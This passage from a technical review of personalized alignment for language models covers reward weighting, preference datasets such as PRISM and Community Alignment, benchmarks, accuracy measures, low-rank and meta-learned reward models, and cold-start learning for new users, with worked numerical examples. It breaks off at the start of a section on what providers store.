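Researchers chose the weights in all these experiments, and users probably could not do so reliably. Equal weights gave a helpfulness score of 0.15 when Shi and colleagues combined policies during generation and 0.49 when they averaged parameters, so the same weights can have different effects in different systems. Karouzos and Aletras standardize each reward within a group of responses so that a reward with a larger scale does not dominate. This raised hypervolume from 0.848 to 0.874, but a weight no longer sets a fixed rate of exchange between the original scores. Rame and colleagues suggest a more practical procedure of trying several mixtures on sample prompts and keeping the one that best satisfies the user, though this brings back the problem of learning from people's choices.

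The named qualities may also miss what a user cares about. The resident who wants broad expansion of car-free streets, in three lines, could ask for the length with a brevity setting, but no weighting of helpfulness, harmlessness and humor would express support for the expansion. To add a quality, a developer needs a separate reward model for it and further training. Other methods learn the reward components from data, as Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) do in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, or let users describe their preferences in ordinary language.

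Finally, an automatic judge may reward an obvious display of a quality more than an answer that suits the user. An answer full of jokes is easy to recognize as humorous, whether or not the user finds it funny. In Jang and colleagues' results, GPT-4, which had also labeled the training comparisons, preferred averaged policies to prompted training in 53 percent of decided comparisons, while crowdworkers did so in only 44 percent. This gap gives some reason for caution, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 favored style over fit, because the crowdworkers were also judging by assigned preferences instead of their own. When GPT-4 judged general helpfulness instead, ordinary RLHF ranked first, so some of the gain on the chosen qualities probably came from doing worse on others that nobody had listed.

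## Records of identified people's choices: datasets and benchmarks

To test a method on people's own preferences, researchers need to know which choices came from the same person, and a consistent random code for each person is enough. Each person must also have made enough choices to train a model on some and test it on the rest. Several people should have judged the same responses, since otherwise their choices may differ only because they asked about different things. The responses should also differ in ways that appeal to different tastes. If one response is plainly wrong, almost everyone rejects it, and a pooled model predicts the choice as well as a personalized one.

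*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures how far datasets meet the last requirement by the share of pairs on which at least one person disagrees with the others. That share is 100 percent in the simulated data that Jang and colleagues built from opposed instructions, and 49 percent for five people who judged summaries of Reddit posts.

### PRISM

The best-known dataset of this kind is PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The team collected it in late 2023 from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including British and American samples matched to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Participants first described their values and wrote instructions for how an AI model should always behave. They also rated the importance of various model qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality,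 fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with little spread, while sharing the participant's values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

Each participant then held six conversations: two on any subject, two on something connected with their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model continued the conversation and offered two responses at each turn. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

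Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to write at most 50 words, so that length would not sway the ratings. The limit also removed a common source of disagreement that *Diverging Preferences* identifies. The slider records how strongly a person prefers one response to another, but they acknowledge that scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

No model suited everyone. In the American sample, participants chose the most popular model only about 45 percent of the time when it was offered with three others. Some of this spread could be noise from people choosing inconsistently among similar answers.

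PRISM is a weak test of personalization because participants held few conversations and wrote their own prompts, so differences in topic can be mistaken for differences in preference. Kirk and colleagues found some clusters of nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked, and preferences still differed within these clusters. But *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which uses PRISM to test personalized reward models, has only about six conversations from each of 1,287 users, half of them for training. Participants also skew White, Western and educated. A later experiment, discussed below, recruited some of them again.

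### Community Alignment

A dataset can't show a preference for a kind of response that nobody was offered. Suppose some people who write "I'm struggling with a loss" want an answer that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If a model writes the religious answer 4 percent of the time, it will appear in only 15 percent of sets of four independent samples. In the other 85 percent, both groups choose among secular answers, and their choices may look the same.

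In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found this problem in 21 language models. They first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, participants chose among a default response from Llama and three edited ones, two expressing opposite values and one balanced. The values came from two dimensions along which countries differ in the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational, and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression.

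People in every country varied widely on both dimensions. The models' English responses almost all leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values, and the range of those responses covered only 41 percent of people's scores. Sampling with more randomness did not reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values.

To address this, the researchers had one model write all the responses together and told it to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival-oriented response from 30 to 53 percent.

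One experiment tested whether more varied responses help training, using PRISM's prompts and having GPT-4o choose the response that better fitted a given value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples barely moved toward that value, even when the samples came from 21 models. Models fine-tuned on the more varied responses beat the originals about 70 to 90 percent of the time. The experiment shows that the responses available to choose from limit what a model can learn, but because GPT-4o both labeled the training data and judged the results, it doesn't show that people would prefer the trained models.

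Zhang and colleagues used the same sampling to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn, annotators chose among three varied responses and a default one from Llama. They explained their choice in 44 percent of comparisons. Annotators wrote some of the prompts themselves, and many annotators received the same prompts for others.

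Varied responses make differences between people easier to detect, but they also make people disagree more often than they would about a model's ordinary answers. The gain from personalization on this dataset may therefore be larger than users would notice in an assistant that gives only ordinary answers.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues published their comparisons of Reddit summaries in 2020, before personalization was a common goal. The dataset is useful for personalization because it includes annotators' identifiers and a few annotators did much of the labeling. Dong and colleagues keep the five who labeled the most pairs, while *One Adapts to Any* keeps the 40 who labeled at least 50.

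| Dataset | People | Typical comparisons per person | People judging the same item |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 | Usually 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Reddit summaries | 40 | 3,750 | Several |

The Reddit data can show how well a method learns one person's taste from thousands of choices, but its 40 annotators are too few to represent a population, and they all did the same narrow task. Community Alignment is a better compromise for testing assistants, though 67 comparisons are few once a researcher has set some aside for testing.

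### Datasets with constructed users

Simulated users can make as many choices as a researcher wants. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset of 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, all from strong models. Ten existing reward models score every response. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, so new weights create a new user. The user's reward for a response is the weighted sum of its ten scores.

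PersonalLLM's users disagree more than language models that play personas. In a population of 1,000 users, one response won a majority of votes on only about half of the prompts, compared with nearly 90 percent for 500 personas. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their users closely resemble people. The design also favors low-rank reward models, which assume that every user's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared components, because PersonalLLM's users are built that way.

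*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) uses role-play instead of real people's choices. Its 1,586 personas combine US census records with invented personality traits and habits. GPT-4 answered each of 3,868 prompts from PRISM, then rewrote the answer to suit a persona, and the dataset treats the rewritten answer as the persona's choice. When GPT-4 played the persona and compared the two answers, it chose the rewritten one 96 percent of the time.

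In a check, 80 people each imitated one persona, and their choices mostly agreed well with GPT-4's (Cohen's kappa was between 0.6 and 0.8). This agreement shows only that GPT-4's choices are similar to what people think such a person would choose. Real people with the same age, job and religion might not make those choices, and might differ from one another. Of 63 studies with synthetic personas reviewed in *Whose Personae?* (2025), only 35 percent explicitly discussed whether the personas were representative.

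### Personalized RewardBench

A reward model that picks the better-written response will often be right, which can hide a failure to personalize. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent this. It uses 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society, each from a different user, from a dataset that lists about five things each user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one response that covered those things and another written to avoid them.

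Five annotators rated the responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers regenerated those that the annotators found unsatisfactory. For meeting the user's own requirements, the preferred responses averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 and the rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49. The rejected responses also scored 0.27 to 0.67 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, so a model could still identify some of the preferred responses from general quality alone, although Ma and colleagues conclude that the two differ only in how well they suit the user.

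The best reward model, Gemini-3-Flash, chose correctly on 72 to 76 percent of pairs, depending on the subject. It received no information about the user, so this result reflects overlap between individual requirements and what most people want. With the user's requirements in the prompt, it scored 98 to 99 percent. These figures may overstate Gemini's accuracy, because Ma and colleagues state in their main text that it wrote the responses, although they name Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in an appendix. Five reward models trained for personalization on other data scored between 49 and 68 percent, also without user profiles.

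A benchmark is more useful if high-scoring reward models also lead to better answers. Ma and colleagues tested this with six reward models, using each to select among 16 answers and to train a small policy. The benchmark's ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the selection results and 0.37 with the training results. These correlations were higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but with only six models, they could easily have arisen by chance. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy came second in both tests.

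The benchmark also has only one question per user, and the users never chose between the responses. It measures whether a reward model can recognize an answer that meets listed requirements, which is easier to check than whether an answer suits a user's taste.

### Measuring success

The usual measure is accuracy, the share of a person's held-out choices that a model predicts correctly. *One Adapts to Any*, like the tests of PAL, separates seen users from unseen ones. On the Reddit data, it trains on 100 or 150 pairs from each seen user and gives the model 50 pairs from each unseen user. Tests can also separate seen prompts from unseen ones. PERSONA tests each persona on 50 prompts from the pool used to train on other personas and 50 from outside that pool.

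A personalized model's accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of a pooled model trained on the same data. On the Reddit summaries, each of the five annotators agreed with the majority on 81 to 87 percent of pairs, so a pooled model that always predicted the majority choice would match each annotator's choices at that rate. These figures are somewhat inflated because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority, and even five people choosing at random would each agree with their majority 69 percent of the time.

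People's inconsistency limits how accurately a model can predict their choices. Dong and colleagues estimate from experience with surveys that people's consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9, but these datasets lack the repeated questions needed to measure it. Suppose a person asked twice gives the same answer 90 percent of the time. If the person is certain about 80 percent of pairs and chooses at random on the rest, no model can exceed 90 percent accuracy. If the person is equally unsure about every pair, the limit is about 95 percent. On the Reddit data, these limits would leave between 3 and 14 points for personalization to gain. Simulated users who always answer the same way leave more room for improvement, so gains on them tend to look larger.

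Accuracy also covers only existing responses. To evaluate new ones, researchers often ask a language model which of two answers suits the user better and report a win rate. If the judge is right 80 percent of the time and its errors are random, a true win rate of 70 percent appears as 62 percent. Errors that favor one style can raise or lower the figure. Ma and colleagues' judge agreed with human ratings on 97.5 percent of pairs, but the answers in each pair were designed to differ sharply, and a judge may do worse when they are close.

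All these averages can hide people whom a model serves badly. Suppose 85 percent of users share one taste and 15 percent have another, and everyone contributes the same number of test choices:

| | Majority | Minority | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 88% | 56% | 83.2% |
| Personalized model | 92% | 40% | 84.2% |

The majority's gain of 4 points adds 3.4 to the average, and the minority's loss of 16 points subtracts only 2.4. The personalized model therefore has a higher average, although it does worse than a coin toss for the minority. An average that counts both groups equally falls from 72 to 66 percent. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports such an average across groups of personas.

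In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) found a similar split among PersonalLLM's simulated users. Compared with a standard reward model, a personalized method called group preference optimization raised accuracy for the majority from 87.9 to 88.8 percent but lowered it for the minority from 56.7 to 34.0 percent. Their own method raised accuracy for both groups, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Kirk and colleagues found a comparable result for people in PRISM. When they let 100 White participants pick a model for everyone, average ratings across the population were no worse than when a representative 100 picked it, but participants who were not White were worse off.

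Researchers could instead report accuracy for the worst-served individuals, which doesn't require defining groups. But with few test choices per person, some people will score badly by luck. If a model is right 70 percent of the time for everyone and each person has ten test choices, about 15 percent of people will still score 50 percent or less. A fairer method is to use half of each person's test choices to identify the worst-served people and the other half to measure accuracy for them, though PRISM has barely enough choices per person for this.

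## Tests on recorded choices: reward models for individual users

If a dataset records who made each choice, researchers can fit a reward model to each person. The most individual design trains a separate model on each user's choices alone. This prevents other users' tastes from distorting the model, but it leaves only one person's data to learn from. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) represents each response by 4,096 numbers taken from an existing reward model. A separate reward for each user would need a weight for each number, but the paper's split of the PRISM dataset has fewer than four training comparisons per user. Most methods therefore share most of the model across users and fit only a small part to each person.

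### A shared model that receives a user embedding

A user embedding is a short list of numbers, learned from a user's choices, that a shared model takes as an extra input. Variational preference learning gives this list to a reward model. P-RLHF, the method Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) present in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, gives it directly to the policy. A language model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it, and P-RLHF puts a few extra lists in front. Researchers call these soft tokens because they match no word and training can adjust them freely. If the user has written a self-description, its tokens also go in front, so the model receives both stated preferences and those that appear only in choices.

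In one version, a user's soft tokens are the sum of a generic set and a personal offset. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, use a more economical version with a bank of K shared blocks of soft tokens, V₁ to V_K, and K mixing weights for each user:

user's soft tokens = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_K V_K

Each block has ten soft tokens, or 40,960 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, the model they trained. With a bank of five blocks, a user would need only five personal weights.

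The training method, P-DPO, extends DPO. The loss for each comparison is

α × (DPO loss with the user's soft tokens) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss with a generic user's soft tokens)

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5 and a user chooses a terse answer that most people would reject. If the model's implied reward difference is 1 in favor of the terse answer with the user's soft tokens and 1 against it with the generic ones, the two losses are 0.31 and 1.31, and the total is 0.81. Training can reduce the personal loss by changing this user's weights. It also moves the generic user slightly toward terse answers, but other people's choices push it back. The generic user thus comes to represent common preferences, and newcomers get its soft tokens. If α were 1, training would never fit the generic user, and if it were 0, it would never fit the personal weights.

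Li and colleagues report that P-RLHF beat ordinary RLHF and prompting on two synthetic tasks and on PRISM. But in a later blinded trial with PRISM participants, P-DPO was only marginally better than ordinary DPO trained on everyone's choices.

### Low-rank reward models

A low-rank reward model restricts the personal part further. A shared network computes a few features of each response to a prompt, and a user's reward is a weighted sum of them:

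r(user, response) = w₁f₁(response) + w₂f₂(response) + … + w_B f_B(response)

Suppose A's values minus B's on two features are 0.8 and −0.5. For a user with weights (1, 2), the reward difference is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing A is 0.45. For a user with weights (2, 1), the difference is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1 and the probability is 0.75. If the first user chooses A, one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 moves that user's weights to (1.44, 1.73) and the predicted probability to 0.57.

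The name comes from a table of rewards with a row for each user and a column for each response. With 1,000 users and 10,000 responses, the table contains 10 million rewards. If five features are enough, 5,000 user weights and 50,000 feature values determine all of them. Recommender systems use the same idea to predict what customers will like. But a language model can write far more responses than any table could hold, so the features have to be computed from the text.

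LoRe learns the features and the training users' weights together by maximizing the probability of the users' recorded choices. It averages the loss within each user before summing across users, so people who labeled more pairs don't count for more. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights. The weights must add up to 1 and can't be negative, so LoRe can represent a user who dislikes what one feature rewards only if another feature rewards the opposite.

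Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use the same two stages in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. They point out that once the features are fixed, fitting the model to a new user is a simple classification problem that can be solved reliably with a few examples.

A third method, PReF, also builds each user's reward from shared base rewards. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, infer a user's weights on these rewards from ten answers. In their human evaluation, the personalized responses won 67 percent of comparisons with GPT-4o's default responses. Some of that advantage may come from the individual weights, and some from optimizing for qualities that nearly everyone likes. A comparison with responses optimized for the average user would separate the two.

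A developer can use a personalized reward to train a policy or, while the model is in use, to pick the best of several responses, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) notes. Picking among responses requires no further training, but the model has to write several responses for each one the user sees.

The features also depend on the network that produces them. In their experiments, Bose and colleagues froze an existing reward model and learned only a final linear layer. They also describe adjusting the earlier layers with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which has 16.8 million entries, the two thin matrices have 262,144 entries in total at rank 32. Adjusting the earlier layers allows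 the shared features to capture distinctions that the original network did not.

LoRA could also reduce the resources that separate models need, by giving each user a small adapter to one frozen network. But even at rank 1, an adapter for a single matrix of this size has 8,192 parameters per user, whereas a low-rank reward model needs only one weight per feature. This difference matters a great deal when each user provides only four comparisons.

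### More people or more choices from each

Barreto and colleagues also ask how a developer should spend a fixed budget of labels. They prove a limit on how far a model's average loss in the training data can be from its average loss over the whole population. With m raters and n labels from each, and losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

[g + √(g² + 18·g·m·(V_within/n + V_between))] / (3m)

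with probability 1 − δ, where g = ln(2/δ). V_within is the average variance of the loss within a rater, and V_between is the variance of raters' average losses. More labels per rater reduce only the first of these terms. Even unlimited labels from the same people leave some error, because those people may not be typical.

Suppose V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. With 6,000 labels, the limit is 0.148 for 20 raters who give 300 labels each, and 0.011 for 1,500 raters who give four each. For a fixed number of labels, the limit is lowest when each rater gives only one. The formula describes how representative the training loss is for a given model, not whether individual tastes can be inferred from the data, so this result shouldn't be taken literally as advice for personalization. Chidambaram and colleagues showed that the distribution of tastes generally can't be inferred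 from one binary choice per person.

### Accuracy on recorded choices

Bose and colleagues compared several methods using the same data and the same frozen representation of the responses. For PRISM, they used 643 seen and 643 unseen users. For the Reddit summaries, they used 20 of each, with 100 or 150 training pairs per seen user and 50 pairs to fit each unseen user. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly, averaged over 20 random splits.

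| Reward model | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | Reddit (100), seen | Reddit (100), unseen | Reddit (150), seen | Reddit (150), unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model, not retrained | 58.8 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 57.3 |
| Pooled | 64.0 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| Variational | 64.6 | 58.2 | 63.6 | 62.1 | 63.4 | 62.7 |
| PAL | 70.8 | 59.0 | 64.1 | 64.9 | 64.4 | 63.8 |
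| LoRe | 71.0 | 71.0 | 65.0 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.7 |

LoRe had the highest accuracy in every column. The two older methods did worse than the pooled model on unseen PRISM users, and on unseen Reddit annotators when there were 150 training pairs per seen user. On Reddit, LoRe's lead over the pooled model for unseen users shrank from 6.2 to 2.4 points when the number of training pairs per seen user rose from 100 to 150. More pooled data could therefore also provide much of the gain that LoRe showed at 100 pairs.

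The 10-point gain for unseen PRISM users is surprisingly large. LoRe and the pooled model are both linear in the same 4,096 numbers, so for any fixed set of user weights, LoRe is equivalent to some pooled model. Its advantage must come from the four or so comparisons used to fit each new user, or from a pooled baseline that was not fully optimized. If there were two equally common types of people who never chose at random and who disagreed on a share d of pairs, four comparisons would identify a new user's type with probability 1 − (1 − d)⁴, and knowing the type would add d/2 to accuracy. A 10-point gain would then require d to be about 28 percent, or higher if people are inconsistent. This is possible in PRISM, where tastes varied widely, but the result needs replication.

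The pooled baseline, trained on about 2,500 pairs, may also have been weak. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a pooled model on 21,474 PRISM pairs and adjusted the network's layers with LoRA. That model reached 64.0 percent on people outside the training data. This is 3 points higher than Bose and colleagues' baseline, but the comparison is rough because the test pairs were different.

Reruns like these also use modified versions of the older methods. For their own benchmark, Ma and colleagues kept only the reward-modeling part of variational preference learning and replaced PAL's text encoder. Bose and colleagues left the Community Alignment dataset out of their comparison.

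### Accuracy on constructed users

LoRe's gains were more consistent on PersonalLLM, whose simulated users are weighted combinations of ten existing reward models. Each of 1,000 unseen users supplied nine comparisons. When most users followed a single reward model closely, LoRe predicted 93.3 percent of unseen users' choices, compared with 86.4 percent for the pooled model and 86.5 percent for both older methods. When users' weights were more evenly spread, LoRe reached 96.1 percent and the pooled model reached 93.1 percent.

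LoRe has an advantage here because these users' scores are weighted sums by design, which is how LoRe models users. Each comparison also pairs the response a user scores highest with the one that user scores lowest, which makes the choice easier to predict than most real ones.

Models with interpretable components have also been tested mainly on constructed preferences. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of mixture as MiCRo and found that ordinary training made its reward functions, or experts, nearly interchangeable. They added three terms to the loss. Two encourage the router to use few experts for each prompt and to use all of them about equally over many prompts, and the third encourages the experts' judgments to be uncorrelated.

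They adapted the model to a new preference by freezing the experts and adjusting only the router with 50 examples. On seven criteria from the RPR dataset, this raised accuracy from 46.3 to 72.1 percent. Ordinary experts, which lack the extra terms, gained 9.6 points. On PersonalLLM's simulated users the gain was only 2.5 points, though ordinary experts lost 0.7. The extra terms also lowered general accuracy, which was 70.2 percent on a dataset of Reddit answers, compared with 72.9 percent for ordinary experts.

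The experts' descriptions are less informative about taste than "interpretable" might suggest. They identify the prompts on which each expert has influence, such as competitive mathematics problems for one and requests for a summary for another, but not which kind of answer it favors. A user would need to know that to check a personal profile.

### Correcting for how people use the scale

PRISM participants also scored responses, and some people score more generously than others. Raj's method leaves the shared reward model unchanged and fits a straight line for each rater:

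score = slope × shared reward + offset + noise

With few scores, a rater's own line is unreliable, so the method pulls its slope and offset toward the population's values. This is called shrinkage. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance of the true values across raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points across raters, single scores have a noise of 25 points, and a rater's scores average 20 points above what the population's line predicts. With five scores, V is 625/5 = 125 and ω is 0.44, so the method raises the rater's offset by 8.9 points. With 50 scores, ω is 0.89 and the increase is 17.8 points.

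On PRISM, the typical error in predicting a score fell from 25.5 points with one line for all raters to 23.7 with a separate line for each rater. Adding shrinkage lowered it to 23.3, which is 8.6 percent below the single-line error. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5 percent, so most of the benefit came from learning which raters give high scores. Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3 percent, because a line with a positive slope never changes which of two responses scores higher.

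Shrinkage therefore can't help an assistant choose a better answer for a particular user. It could still be useful where training depends on the size of rewards or combines scores from several people. But it made predictions worse for 28 percent of raters, and Raj recommends checking whether minorities are the ones affected, since the method pulls people with few scores most strongly toward the average. Age, region, education and political orientation explained too little of the variation in slopes and offsets to replace individual data.

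### Why the gains on real choices are small

Apart from LoRe's result on PRISM, personalized models have gained only a few points on recorded choices, and some have lost accuracy. Noise in the labels is one possible reason. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, propose a model in which everyone has the same reward function but some people follow it more reliably:

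P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (r(A) − r(B))))

where s is the person's reliability. With a reward difference of 1, someone with s = 2 chooses A 88 percent of the time, and someone with s = 0.5 does so 62 percent of the time. The right answer for both is still A. If people differed only in this way, identifying reliable raters would help to train a pooled model, and there would be no individual tastes to learn.

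Noise doesn't look like the main obstacle on the Reddit data, however. Five prolific annotators agreed with their majority on 81 to 87 percent of pairs, while every model in the table scored below 67 percent. The agreement figures are somewhat inflated, and the table covers more annotators, but the gap is wide. The models evidently fail to capture much of what annotators agree on, so a better shared model might help more than better personal weights.

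Having few choices from each person hurts some methods. On PRISM, PAL predicted 70.8 percent of seen users' choices but only 59.0 percent of unseen users', and Raj's shrinkage improved on fitting a separate line for each rater. But scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because LoRe's gain was smaller for the Reddit annotators than for the PRISM users, even though each annotator supplied 50 pairs to fit their weights, over ten times as many as each PRISM user.

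Shared taste fits the Reddit results better. With 150 pairs from each training user, the pooled model was about as accurate for new annotators as for those it was trained on. Personalization also may not help even when users differ. Barreto and colleagues compare choosing a response before and after learning who the user is. If half of the users prefer A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.6, A is the better choice for everyone, so knowing the user doesn't improve the choice. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, knowing the user raises the expected success rate from 50 to 90 percent. Their analysis also shows that when everyone agrees, a personalized model may need more data to match a pooled one. On PersonalLLM, LoRe's lead fell from 6.9 to 3.0 points as the simulated users became more alike.

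Kirk and colleagues suggest that the gains are also small because a pooled model can personalize through the prompt. Suppose 30 percent of all users want religious advice, but 80 percent of those who ask how to pray do. A pooled model that learns to give religious answers to that question already suits 80 percent of the people who ask it, so individual data can improve only the other 20 percent of cases. This could have happened in PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts, but it can't explain the small gains on Reddit, where the annotators all judged summaries of other people's posts. Researchers could measure the effect by comparing the gain from personalization on prompts that users wrote with the gain on prompts that everyone received. Community Alignment contains both kinds of prompt.

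## Learning curves and privacy tests: what a new user must give

A personalized system faces a cold-start problem with a new user, who has made no choices, so it must start from what it knows about other people. How quickly it should move from the population's tastes to the user's own depends on how much people differ.

Suppose that people choose the shorter of two answers 60 percent of the time on average, and that individual rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4. If a new user has made n choices, k of them for the shorter answer, Bayes' rule gives an estimated rate of

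(6 + k) / (10 + n)

The population therefore has as much weight as ten of the user's own choices. For a user who always picks the longer answer, the estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.50 after two choices, 0.30 after ten and 0.12 after forty. If people differed more, with parameters of 0.6 and 0.4, the population would have the weight of only one choice, and the estimate would fall to 0.20 after two choices.

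### Learning a starting point

Meta-learning trains a model to adapt quickly. *One Adapts to Any* applies it to a low-rank reward model with two base rewards. For each training user, the method takes one gradient step from a shared set of starting weights, using 10 percent of that user's choices. It then tests the adjusted weights on the other 90 percent and uses the errors to improve the starting weights and the base rewards. Because this training optimizes predictions made after one step, the starting weights may be slightly worse for someone who has given no choices than weights from pooled training, which optimizes predictions made without any adjustment.

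The gains on real people's choices were small. For unseen PRISM users, who each supplied about three conversations, accuracy was 64.9 percent, compared with 64.2 percent for a pooled model. For unseen annotators of Reddit summaries, who each supplied 50 pairs, it was 69.5 percent, compared with 68.2 percent. When the researchers fitted each PRISM user's weights without the meta-learned starting point, accuracy fell to 63.1 percent, below the pooled model. The starting point evidently helps mainly by preventing overfitting to a handful of choices.

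The same experiments cast doubt on LoRe's 10-point lead for unseen PRISM users. Here LoRe reached 63.1 percent, 1.1 points behind the pooled model, compared with the 71.0 percent that Bose and colleagues reported. Both experiments used embeddings from an existing reward model and almost the same number of PRISM users, so the earlier result looks fragile.

### Using choices as part of the input

A model can also adapt in context, taking the user's earlier choices as input while its parameters stay fixed. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) analyzes a simplified version of the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and proves that it can mispredict some unseen users even with unlimited choices from them.

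The simplified model multiplies each choice (+1 or −1) by the difference between the two responses' features, averages the results, and applies a fixed linear transformation. Suppose the responses differ in only one feature, always by 1. A user whose weight on that feature is w then produces an average of tanh(w/2), which is 0.46 if w is 1 and 0.96 if w is 4. If the fixed transformation is multiplication by 2.16, it gives the correct weight for the first user but 2.1 instead of 4 for the second. The model would then predict that the second user chooses the favored response 89 percent of the time instead of 98 percent. With several features, such distortions can also change which response the model predicts the user will choose.

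Ordinary logistic regression recovers the weights from binary choices alone, given enough varied choices from one person. Sun and colleagues conclude that such adaptation is impossible even for expressive transformers, but their proof doesn't support this, because the problem comes from the fixed linear step.

To remedy this, they record how long people take to choose. They assume a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences produce faster choices. In that model, the average choice divided by the average response time is exactly twice the reward difference, so a linear step is enough.

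They tested this with GPT-2, a small older language model, on 42 people's choices between pairs of foods, where each person would receive one food from the chosen pair at random. Response times improved accuracy for people outside the training data, as the table below shows. But the participants had also rated every food from −10 to 10, and the model used those ratings as features, so a new user gave much more information than the 4 to 16 choices in the table. Response times would be harder to interpret for chatbot answers, because long answers take longer to read.

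### Training on synthetic users

Few datasets contain choices from many identified people, so Singh, Hsu and colleagues generated more than a million synthetic preferences for *FSPO* (2025). They trained Llama 3.2 3B to answer a user's questions with a few of that user's labeled preference pairs in its input. For their test on general questions, they created 1,500 personas, 30 for each combination of age group, region and gender.

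Many personas were too vague to determine a choice. The same persona might prefer vegan recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. In these cases, a language model picked a response at random and added a detail to the persona to justify that choice. This reduced the average entropy of the labels from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The added details also made the synthetic users more consistent than real people probably are, and their preferences therefore easier to learn.

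| Labeled choices from the new user | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people choosing food, accuracy from choices alone | – | – | 58.1% | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| Real people choosing food, accuracy with response times | – | – | 60.5% | 66.7% | 70.5% |
| FSPO with synthetic users, win rate over the original model | 65.7% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 82.6% | – |

An automatic judge decided the win rates in the last row. A model trained with the same loss, but apparently without users' choices in its input, won 72.4 percent of its comparisons, so FSPO needed more than four choices to beat what looks like pooled training. When FSPO wrote a description of the user before answering, its win rate rose to 90.3 percent, close to the 90.9 percent the original model reached when given the true persona. But eight binary choices on a given set of questions can distinguish at most 256 users, so the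 differences that mattered in this test must have been simpler than the number of personas suggests.

Singh and colleagues also recruited 50 real people, who labeled some pairs of answers and then compared answers to 11 new questions. The participants preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's in 68.2 percent of comparisons, and to an imitation-trained model's in 72.3 percent. This is good evidence that training on synthetic users can produce answers that real people like. It doesn't show how much the participants' own labels contributed, because neither comparison model was trained on preferences pooled across users. The questions also asked for recommendations, such as travel ideas, and didn't involve conflicts over values.

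### Better questions and demographic guesses

A system can reduce the number of choices it needs from a new user by asking more informative questions. This halved the number in a simulated control task with variational preference learning. The system can also start from the average of the user's demographic group instead of the whole population, but this often helps less than it seems to.

Suppose the population in the opening example consists of two equally large groups, with average rates of 0.65 and 0.55 for choosing the shorter answer. The variance of individual rates is 0.0218 in the whole population and 0.0193 within the groups. Knowing someone's group therefore removes 0.0025 of the variance, only slightly more than the 0.0020 removed on average by observing one of their choices.

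A developer who treats a group as more uniform than it is will give the group average too much weight. Suppose a member of the first group picks the longer answer ten times. If the group average counts as ten choices, the estimated probability that this person picks the shorter answer falls from 0.65 to 0.325, but if it counts as 100, the estimate only falls to 0.59. Estimates for people who give few choices stay closest to the group average. Demographics were also a poor substitute for individual data when Raj modeled PRISM participants' scores.

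### What providers store and what they can infer

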